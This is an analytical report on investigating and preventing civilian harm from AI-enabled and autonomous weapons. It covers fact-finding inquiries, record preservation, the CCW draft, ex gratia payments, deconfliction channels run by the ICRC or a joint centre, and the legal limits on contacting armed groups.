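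Article 90 of Additional Protocol I created the International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission, a body of fifteen independent experts who can investigate alleged serious violations of the laws of war and offer to help restore respect for them. The Commission began work in 1991, and more than 70 states have accepted its authority in advance. If both sides in a war have done so, either can request an inquiry into the other's conduct. Otherwise the accused side must consent. Neither the United States nor Iran has ratified the Protocol, so an inquiry into Minab would need both governments' consent.

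That requirement has kept the Commission almost idle. After the 2015 attack on its hospital in Kunduz, MSF asked for an inquiry. The Commission offered its services to the American and Afghan governments, but neither consented.

The Commission did not begin its first inquiry until 2017, and no belligerent had requested it. On 23 April that year, a vehicle of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), which was monitoring the fighting in eastern Ukraine, drove over a mine in territory held by Russian-backed separatists. The explosion killed a paramedic and injured two monitors. The OSCE asked the Commission to lead a forensic investigation, and the separatists let the investigators work at the site.

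The OSCE published a summary within about five months. The team concluded that the vehicle had hit an anti-tank mine, that the OSCE had not been the intended target, and that laying such a mine on a road civilians used had violated humanitarian law. The team did not try to establish who had laid the mine. This probably made it easier for everyone to cooperate, but it left the families without the name of anyone responsible.

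The same bargain might work for an autonomous weapon. In the hypothetical case of State A's lost drone, A and its neutral neighbour C could agree in peacetime to let the Commission examine any border incident, but only to establish what the weapon did and why. A would know in advance that the inquiry would not name its officers. A forensic team can identify a mine from its crater, but wreckage alone might not show why a drone's software chose a target, so the agreement would have to give the experts access to the drone's records.

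### Which records an investigator would need

The Kunduz inquiry could rely heavily on cockpit recordings and phone logs, but after an AI-enabled strike, much of the evidence is scattered among databases, software companies and people outside the armed force.

| Record | What it could show | Who is likely to hold it |
|---|---|---|
| The target's file, with the date and source of every entry | Whether someone had reported a change or flagged old data | Intelligence agency and military command |
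| The no-strike list as it stood that day, and notices received | Whether the site was on it | Military command, with copies of notices at the UN and aid organisations |
| The software's suggestions, the data on the screen and the user's actions | Whether the software proposed the target, and how long someone looked at it | Military command, perhaps the contractor |
| The exact version of the software, its settings and test results | Whether investigators can reproduce the suggestion | Contractors |
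| Approvals and legal advice | Who accepted the target, and on what information | Military command |
| The weapon's instructions and flight log | Whether it hit what its operators meant it to hit | The unit that fired it, perhaps the manufacturer |
| Calls and messages | When someone first raised the alarm | Duty officers, phone companies and callers |
| Satellite images, fragments, medical records and names | Which weapon hit the site, and whom it killed | Satellite companies, hospitals, families and NGOs |

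With an autonomous weapon, the investigator would also need what its sensors recorded just before the attack, how its software classified the target, what limits an officer had set, and when the weapon lost its communications link. Some of this may be stored only on the weapon and destroyed with it.

Investigating a strike is more complicated when contractors supply the software. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that CENTCOM used Claude, an AI model from Anthropic, through Palantir's Maven in the Iran campaign. Albergotti describes Claude's role there as searching and summarising documents. According to Amnesty International USA, Anthropic's chief executive told Bloomberg that he did not know whether or how the military had used the company's software to select targets in Iran. Amnesty criticised him for shifting the blame to the military.

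His answer is plausible, since a company may have no view of what its customer does on a classified network. It also shows how the evidence can be divided. The armed force would have the questions its staff typed and the answers they received, while the developer would know how the version of the model they used had been trained and tested. If the developer has replaced the model by the time the inquiry begins, nobody may be able to repeat the query. A contract could require the company to keep, for several years, every version the armed force used in targeting, and to give investigators access to it under the same security rules as its own staff.

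Somebody also has to order people to keep the records. Systems often delete logs automatically to save space, and a unit in the middle of a campaign will not stop to check. The safest rule is to preserve everything in the table as soon as anyone makes a credible allegation, before deciding whether it is true. Keeping copies that reveal any later changes would make it harder to doctor a log. Storage should cost little compared with the strike itself.

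Families, aid organisations and investigators need different information. A family needs to know whose weapon killed their child, why, and what will happen next. An aid organisation needs to know whether its notice arrived. Only an investigator with a security clearance needs the raw logs. In the Minab case, the cause could probably be made public while much of the file stays secret. The senators asked for an unclassified account of this kind.

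### What the CCW draft asks of states

States in the CCW agreed in 2019 that people must remain responsible for decisions about using weapons, because accountability cannot pass to a machine. The December 2025 draft adds a responsible chain of command and internal mechanisms for investigating and reporting incidents.

The United States had an internal mechanism in the case of Minab. A general investigated, interviewed the service members involved and reported to the command. But a duty to have internal mechanisms is weak, because it does not by itself oblige a government to keep particular logs, answer the victims, share anything with the state where the strike happened or publish a result by a certain date. A government could comply without releasing the report or acting on it.

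A second problem is that the draft's definition leaves out strikes in which a person approves the target. The instrument would therefore not cover the Minab strike, even if software had proposed the school. If armed forces continue to use AI mainly to propose targets, as they seem to have done in Iran, an instrument limited to autonomous weapons will miss many of the strikes that most need investigating. A 2023 political declaration on military AI, which the United States drafted and more than 50 states endorsed, does cover such software. It calls for documentation that a state's own defence personnel can audit, but outsiders again get no access.

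States have changed the draft since then and can change it again while they write the instrument. A useful addition would require a state that receives a credible report of civilian harm to preserve a fixed set of records, confirm receipt to the sender, and publish at least a summary within a set time. Governments that reject binding rules could accept the same text as a voluntary commitment. Extending the requirement to AI decision-support systems would be harder because it would reopen the argument over the definition.

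### Does an early admission cost too much?

Government lawyers have reason to be cautious, because an admission can support claims for compensation, end careers and give the enemy material for propaganda. Early accounts are also often wrong. When a US drone killed ten civilians in Kabul on 29 August 2021, the Pentagon first defended the strike, then had to withdraw its account.

For the United States as a state, the legal risk in a case like Minab is fairly small. American courts generally do not hear claims from foreigners about combat, and neither the United States nor Iran belongs to the International Criminal Court. American silence also did not prevent the UN mission from concluding that the United States had committed a war crime. A documented account of the error might have helped to counter the charge of recklessness, though it might also have supported the charge if commanders did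 ignore warnings.

Individual officers have more to fear. Just Security cites Article 92 of the US military's criminal code, which punishes dereliction of duty even when it is unintentional. A prosecutor would have to show that an officer had a duty to check the data, knew or should have known of that duty, and negligently failed to carry it out. An analyst who admits skipping the check therefore risks prosecution. The US Air Force's approach to serious crashes offers a partial remedy. It conducts one investigation for safety, in which it can promise witnesses confidentiality, and a separate one for legal purposes. After a strike, a safety investigation could find and correct outdated target data within weeks, without waiting for the legal one to finish. Victims' families may object to keeping testimony secret, so the public version of the report should include the facts about the target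 and the data.

Propaganda is also a serious concern, but the Pentagon made it worse by saying so little about Minab. That left the story to Iran's government, which had its own reasons to distort it. The government restricted foreign journalists and pressed families to take part in a state funeral. Iran's negotiators called their team "Minab 168", and the country's footballers arrived at the World Cup wearing pins with that number.

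The Kabul case suggests that a military can admit a mistake faster without serious legal consequences. The Pentagon acknowledged its mistake after 19 days and explained how it had happened. It later offered the families payments but punished nobody. That outcome angered the families, but it gives little support to the fear that disclosure leads directly to court. This is only one case, and the war in Afghanistan was already over for the United States, so officials had less to lose than in March 2026.

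A first statement could avoid legal conclusions. By the second week of March, the Pentagon could have written: "Our missiles struck the school in Minab. We had listed the building as military on the basis of old information. We are checking other targets for the same error." This would have revealed no secret, because video already showed a Tomahawk hitting the neighbouring base. The last sentence would have mattered most to people living near those other targets.

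Governments can also pay without accepting liability. Such payments are called *ex gratia*, Latin for "as a favour". The United States has used them after several comparable mistakes:

- **Iran Air Flight 655.** In 1988 the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner that its crew took for a fighter, killing 290 people. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims, without admitting legal liability.
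- **The Chinese embassy in Belgrade.** In 1999 US aircraft bombed the embassy after planners had relied on an outdated map, and three people died. Washington paid $4.5 million to the families and the injured, and later agreed to pay $28 million for the building.
- **Kunduz.** The US military paid about $6,000 for each person killed in the hospital and $3,000 for each person injured.

The first case is encouraging because the United States and Iran were enemies then too, but settling it took eight years and a lawsuit at the International Court of Justice. The sums paid for people killed by similar mistakes differ greatly, partly because a government negotiated for the families of those killed in Belgrade and on the airliner, while the families in Kunduz had little bargaining power.

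A payment without an explanation can look like an attempt to buy silence, and it does not correct the data behind the strike. But governments can handle the payment and the explanation separately, so a dispute over liability need not delay help for an injured child. If accepting the money directly would put families in danger, a neutral intermediary could deliver it. That danger seems likely in a country where the authorities have reportedly detained people for talking to foreign media.

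## Who could run such a channel, and could armed groups be on it?

A channel's operator staffs it, keeps its list of contacts and decides who may see a message. In the hypothetical case of State A's lost drone, the clinic would want an operator whose calls A's officers answer. State B, A's enemy, would want one that keeps B's secrets from A. There are four main candidates for the role, though two armed forces can also do without an operator.

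| Operator | Real arrangement | Whom it can reach | What it may do with what it learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICRC | Transfer of Congolese soldiers, 2025 | States and most armed groups | Raise it in confidence with those responsible, but normally not testify |
| OCHA | Notification in Yemen and Syria | Mainly states | Keep records that UN inquiries can use |
| Neutral state | Swiss messages between the United States and Iran, 2020 | Governments that accept it | Whatever the two sides have agreed |
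| Joint centre | Black Sea grain centre, 2022–23 | The belligerents taking part, and through them their forces | Each belligerent learns it at once |
| None (direct line) | US-Russian line over Syria, 2015 | Two armed forces | Each side keeps its own record |

For a drone already in the air, a direct line between duty officers is the best choice, because any operator in between would have to relay each message. But a clinic has no access to such a line, and enemies may refuse to set one up.

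A neutral state can carry messages between governments that don't speak to each other. Switzerland began representing American interests in Iran in 1980. On 3 January 2020, hours after an American drone killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani, the US government reportedly sent an encrypted fax to the Swiss embassy in Tehran urging Iran not to escalate, and the Swiss ambassador delivered the message. This works when leaders have a day or two to think, but it is little help when a drone has fuel for fifty minutes, because the ambassador has to drive to a ministry to deliver the message.

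OCHA has the most experience with handling many notices, but its procedures in Yemen took days rather than minutes. The ICRC has wider access. In May 2025 the two sides in the Democratic Republic of Congo jointly asked it to act as an intermediary. It transported 1,359 disarmed government soldiers and their families nearly 2,000 km from Goma to Kinshasa, across an active front line, according to the ICRC's *Frequently asked questions*.

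That operation was planned, and both sides wanted it. To handle drone warnings at any hour, the ICRC would need a permanent duty office and better security than it had in 2021, when intruders broke into its servers. It also keeps its distance from military operations. It would probably agree to tell the clinic to hold back the water tanker, but it might hesitate to pass on a drone's position so that someone could shoot it down.

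### The grain centre in Istanbul

The Joint Coordination Centre brought together representatives of Russia, Ukraine, Turkey and the UN to get grain ships safely out of three Ukrainian ports. Turkey hosted it and the UN provided the secretariat, according to the UN's *Frequently Asked Questions*. A Turkish company was selling armed drones to Ukraine at the time, so a host can have interests of its own as long as both sides accept it as host.

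The Joint Coordination Centre's *Procedures for Merchant Vessels* describe the daily routine. Ukraine submitted the next day's departures by noon, and the centre returned the approved plan by 16:00. The Russian and Ukrainian representatives told all their military authorities about the merchant ships' movements. If the authorities had no objection, the representatives confirmed that every military ship, aircraft and unit in the area knew about the merchant ships. This confirmation covered much more than an acknowledgement did in Yemen.

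Warships, aircraft and drones had to stay at least 10 nautical miles from a merchant ship in the corridor, except in Ukraine's territorial waters. An autonomous weapon could in principle follow such a rule, but it would need updated positions because the protected circle moved with the ship. At 12 knots, a ship covers 10 nautical miles in 50 minutes, so a drone given only the ship's position at launch could run into it an hour later while still avoiding the old circle. The ships had to broadcast their positions continuously on a public tracking system, but a belligerent can fake such signals.

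The centre handled close to 2,000 voyages and more than 32 million tonnes of food, according to the UN's *Joint Coordination Centre for the Black Sea Grain Initiative*. Its weakness was that either belligerent could withdraw. Russia suspended its participation on 29 October 2022 after an attack on its fleet in Sevastopol. The next day, Ship Technology reported, the centre proposed that UN and Turkish teams inspect 40 outbound ships on their own. Ships kept sailing, and Russia returned within days, but in July 2023 it refused to extend the agreement, which ended the centre's work. A joint centre therefore suits a limited task that both sides want done, such as keeping drones out of a corridor, but is a poor choice for an entire war.

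### Why the Red Cross doesn't testify

Belligerents talk to the ICRC partly because they don't expect its staff to testify in court. A memorandum by the ICRC (2016) explains that an army that expected a delegate's notes to be used in a trial would probably keep the delegate out of its prisons and front-line areas. ICRC staff also travel without armed protection, so their safety depends on both sides' trust. The organisation does sometimes speak publicly, for example when private talks have failed repeatedly and serious violations continue.

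The most important legal precedent is a 1999 decision by the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. Prosecutors wanted a former ICRC employee to testify against Blagoje Simić and his co-defendants, and the witness was willing, but on 27 July the judges refused to hear the evidence. According to extracts in the ICRC's *ICTY, The Prosecutor v. Simic et al*, they reasoned that the ICRC cannot carry out its tasks under the Geneva Conventions without confidentiality, so states that ratified the Conventions must have accepted a duty not to disclose its information in court. Because 188 states had ratified them and states generally respected the practice of non-disclosure, the majority also found a rule of customary law. It held that this rule left no room to weigh the ICRC's interest against the need for evidence.

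Judge David Hunt agreed to exclude this witness but rejected an absolute rule. States had granted the ICRC immunity in their own courts, but he did not think this showed that they meant to bind international criminal courts, which did not exist when they adopted the Conventions in 1949. He said judges might need the final say if an ICRC employee's evidence was vital to prove an accused person innocent, or to convict someone in a trial of "transcendental importance".

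An innocent defendant is the harder case for the ICRC, and defendants have in fact tried to obtain its records. Before a US military commission at Guantánamo, defence lawyers asked for reports that the ICRC had given the government. The ICRC opposed the request and claimed an absolute right to non-disclosure.

Rule 73 of the International Criminal Court's rules of evidence, adopted in 2002, gives the ICRC much the same protection. Its information is privileged unless the ICRC agrees to disclose it or has already made it public. If the judges consider a document very important, they must consult the ICRC, but they can't overrule it. No other organisation has this privilege. UN staff have a separate immunity, which the Secretary-General can waive.

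This protection can make it harder to hold a warring party accountable. Suppose the clinic gives its coordinates only to the ICRC, which passes them to A, and A's drone hits the clinic anyway. The clinic's director can testify that she told the ICRC. The proof that A knew is in the ICRC's letter and A's files about it. The ICRC holds that its privilege covers both, and that a leak would not make them admissible. A court might therefore learn that the clinic had asked for protection but not whether A received the request.

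### Would two channels solve the problem?

One remedy is for the clinic to send the same facts by two routes. It gives its coordinates to the ICRC, which discusses them with A in confidence. The clinic also sends A its own signed notice and stores a copy in an archive that investigators can open. Rule 73 allows this because evidence remains admissible if someone obtained it independently of the ICRC. MSF had a similar separate record in Kunduz. It phoned the ICRC during the attack, but its own emails and phone log are public evidence of what it told the US military.

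This works less well for facts that only A knows. If A tells the ICRC that it has lost control of a drone, no outsider has a separate record of that fact. A would be unlikely to repeat the admission on a channel built to collect evidence. Investigators would have to find the same fact in A's flight log, which the ICRC's privilege does not cover because A recorded it independently.

A could also refuse to acknowledge anything that arrives through the second channel, so the archive would prove that the clinic sent a notice but not that A read it. An automatic receipt from A's server would help, as would a rule that a notice counts as received after 24 hours, although A would have to accept this rule in advance. The clinic would also have to update both channels whenever it moved, or A could point to the outdated entry after a strike.

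Whoever runs the evidence channel may lose the belligerents' trust. The two Stanford scholars writing in Articles of War suggest storing confirmations that armed forces received the lists, but they ask whether aid organisations and belligerents would still take part if the system could later be used to assign blame. An article in Just Security proposes a central portal, run by an intergovernmental body, where aid organisations in any conflict could report strikes on them. The office that sends notices would then not have to collect complaints about the armed forces it deals with every day.

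Two channels are worth the extra work. They would preserve most of the evidence of what others told a belligerent, but very little evidence of what the belligerent admitted.

### Armed groups with drones

OCHA has mostly sent notices to states because, as Chatham House wrote in 2024, only states had carried out significant air operations until then. That reason is getting weaker. *ICRC engagement with armed groups in 2025* (Bamber-Zryd, 2025) reports that 12 per cent of armed groups use aerial weapons such as drones, or about 45 groups if the figure applies to all of the more than 380 the ICRC tracks. In Sudan, both the army and the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces use drones. The ICRC's *Sudan* (2026) reports that aerial attacks there caused a worrying increase in civilian harm in autumn 2026, and that armed drones probably carried out most of them.

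The ICRC is in contact with 64 per cent of the groups it tracks, and with 82 per cent of those that are parties to an armed conflict. It discusses access and security guarantees with them, visits their detainees and teaches their members the law of war. It insists that talking to a group does not amount to political recognition. According to Bamber-Zryd, the groups' own reluctance prevents contact with only 2 per cent of them, while state restrictions prevent it with 9 per cent and security conditions with 13 per cent. The figures come from the ICRC's own delegations, and "contact" doesn't mean that anyone can reach a group's drone unit within minutes.

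Geneva Call, a Swiss NGO, persuades armed groups to sign public promises, known as Deeds of Commitment, and monitors whether they keep them. According to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), it worked with 186 groups that year and obtained 15 new written commitments in six countries. It also held eight confidential sessions to give groups feedback on their conduct, based partly on reports from local communities. Geneva Call and Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces wrote practical guidance on using drones lawfully, which reached an estimated 8,950 people. Geneva Call could adapt this guidance, written with a state army, for armed groups and add what a drone operator should do when a warning arrives.

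It can be hard to tell who is speaking for an armed group. The person on the phone may be its commander, a rival or an enemy intelligence officer. Aid workers who have met the commander in person are more likely to recognise him. They can also test the caller by asking for something they can observe, such as a certain checkpoint letting an ambulance through at 15:00. If the ambulance gets through, the caller probably controls the checkpoint, but he may still have no authority over the group's drones.

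Armed groups also split. If a deputy leaves with half the drones and the group's only encrypted device, messages from the device still pass every check, although the deputy no longer speaks for the group. The channel's operator could treat the two factions as separate belligerents, give each its own key and let keys expire after a month unless the holder renews them in person. But heavy fighting, when notices matter most, may prevent the meeting. According to Chatham House, aid organisations have lost touch with armed groups' liaisons during particularly intense hostilities.

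The commander of an armed group has good reason to keep his phone switched off. In April 1996 Russian missiles killed the Chechen leader Dzhokhar Dudayev, reportedly after Russian forces had located his satellite phone. If a strike comes soon after an aid worker calls, the group may also suspect the aid worker of helping the enemy.

An armed group could receive warnings more safely by radio, because a receiver is much harder to locate than a transmitter. An operator could broadcast coded notices at fixed times, and commanders could listen without replying. The operator would not know whether anyone had heard. That uncertainty is tolerable for a clinic's address, which the operator can repeat every day, but not for a request to stop an attack.

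Armed groups could therefore be on a channel, but at first they would mainly receive notices. A two-way line for incidents is realistic only for groups with a stable command, and only if their enemy agrees not to use the line to find them, a promise that would be hard to verify.

### When contact may be a crime

In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the US Supreme Court examined a law that forbids "material support" for groups the government lists as foreign terrorist organisations. An American NGO wanted to teach the PKK, a Kurdish armed group, to use international law to settle disputes peacefully and to petition the UN for relief. Six of the nine justices held that Congress could forbid this. They reasoned that such help could free a group's resources for violence, make it look more legitimate and teach it to use negotiations as a delaying tactic. The law covers training, expert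 advice and other services provided in coordination with the group, but not independent advocacy. The three dissenters thought the government had not shown that teaching peaceful methods would help terrorists.

The Court did not consider warnings about hospitals. Telling a listed group the location of a clinic probably carries less legal risk, because it mainly benefits patients. Teaching the group's drone crews to load a list of protected sites is much closer to the training in the case, even though it is meant to save civilians. The maximum sentence is now normally 20 years, so a cautious NGO might avoid both.

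Similar laws exist elsewhere. In a statement to a UN General Assembly committee, the ICRC (2025) warned that counter-terrorism measures may criminalise humanitarian work, including training belligerents in the law of war. It called for permanent exemptions in national law, which only a limited number of states had adopted. Bamber-Zryd reports that terrorist listings by the states where armed groups operate hinder the ICRC's contact with 18 per cent of all groups and make it impossible with 6 per cent.

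The UN Security Council removed one obstacle in December 2022 by adopting Resolution 2664, which permits funds, goods and services necessary for humanitarian assistance or to support basic human needs, according to Xinhua's *UN sanctions* (2022). Before then, an aid organisation that paid a road toll to a sanctioned group could have violated a UN asset freeze.

The exemption applies only to asset freezes and only to certain organisations, according to IPI's *Safeguarding Humanitarian Action* (2023). These include UN bodies, the ICRC, and NGOs that take part in UN response plans, along with their partners. A local clinic without such ties may not qualify. The resolution also does not cover sanctions that states or the EU impose independently, according to Chatham House's *Humanitarian exceptions* (2022). The United States, Britain and the EU have since added exemptions to some of their own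 sanctions. The exemption originally applied to the UN sanctions against Islamic State and al-Qaida for two years. *An Indefinite Humanitarian Carve-out for the ISIL/al-Qaida UN Sanctions Regime* (Global Observatory, 2024) reports that the Council extended it indefinitely in December 2024.

Suppose an NGO in a UN response plan gives a sanctioned commander a satellite phone. The resolution probably covers the phone if he needs it to let food convoys through, but the connection with aid is much weaker if he is supposed to use it to warn a neighbouring army about stray drones. The resolution doesn't protect the NGO from prosecution under the American law in *Holder* in either case, because that law is a criminal statute, not a UN asset freeze. Including armed groups on an incident channel would therefore require a separate exemption for contacts that prevent or stop attacks, whether or not those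 contacts deliver aid.

### Who may join, and who checks

States worry about misuse, because if an armed force spares every notified building, its enemy has a reason to register an ammunition store as a clinic. In Syria, the government and Russia were accused of attacking medical sites and repeatedly claimed that armed groups were using those sites. A neutral body could check sites to expose such misuse and refute false claims of it.

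OCHA does not carry out such checks. The Stanford scholars note that it could reasonably say it lacks the staff and intelligence tools for them. Checking might also let a belligerent shift its own legal duty to verify targets onto OCHA. Chatham House would instead limit notification to organisations that take part in UN appeals or coordination. The UN knows these organisations, and they have an interest in keeping the list credible.

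NGOs worry about being left off the list. A village clinic that takes no part in UN coordination could not get onto it, and its staff may have avoided the UN to stay independent. The risk is greater if a warring party decides who may join, because it can shut out its critics. In 2025 Israel introduced registration rules that required international NGOs to hand over details of their Palestinian staff. At the end of the year it announced that 37 organisations, including MSF, would lose their licences. Israel said it wanted to keep militants out of aid work, while many NGOs feared for their staff's safety and saw the rules as a means of control. The rules concern permission to work rather than notification, but a force that considers an NGO illegal may not take its notices seriously.

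Armed groups' own hospitals are another gap. They have the same legal protection as any other hospital, but few would meet a requirement to belong to a UN response plan. About 15 per cent of armed groups provide some health care, according to Bamber-Zryd.

The dispute would be easier to settle if the operator checked only who is sending a notice and left the armed force to check how the building is used, since it has to verify its targets anyway. An operator can confirm a clinic's identity with a visit, a known phone number or a recommendation from another aid organisation. If it rejects an applicant, it should give reasons and allow an appeal to someone not involved in the war. In the meantime, it should still forward the coordinates, marked as unchecked, if the applicant agrees. A careless planner might treat that mark as permission to attack, so the agreement with the armed force would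 have to require a closer look at any unchecked site before a strike.
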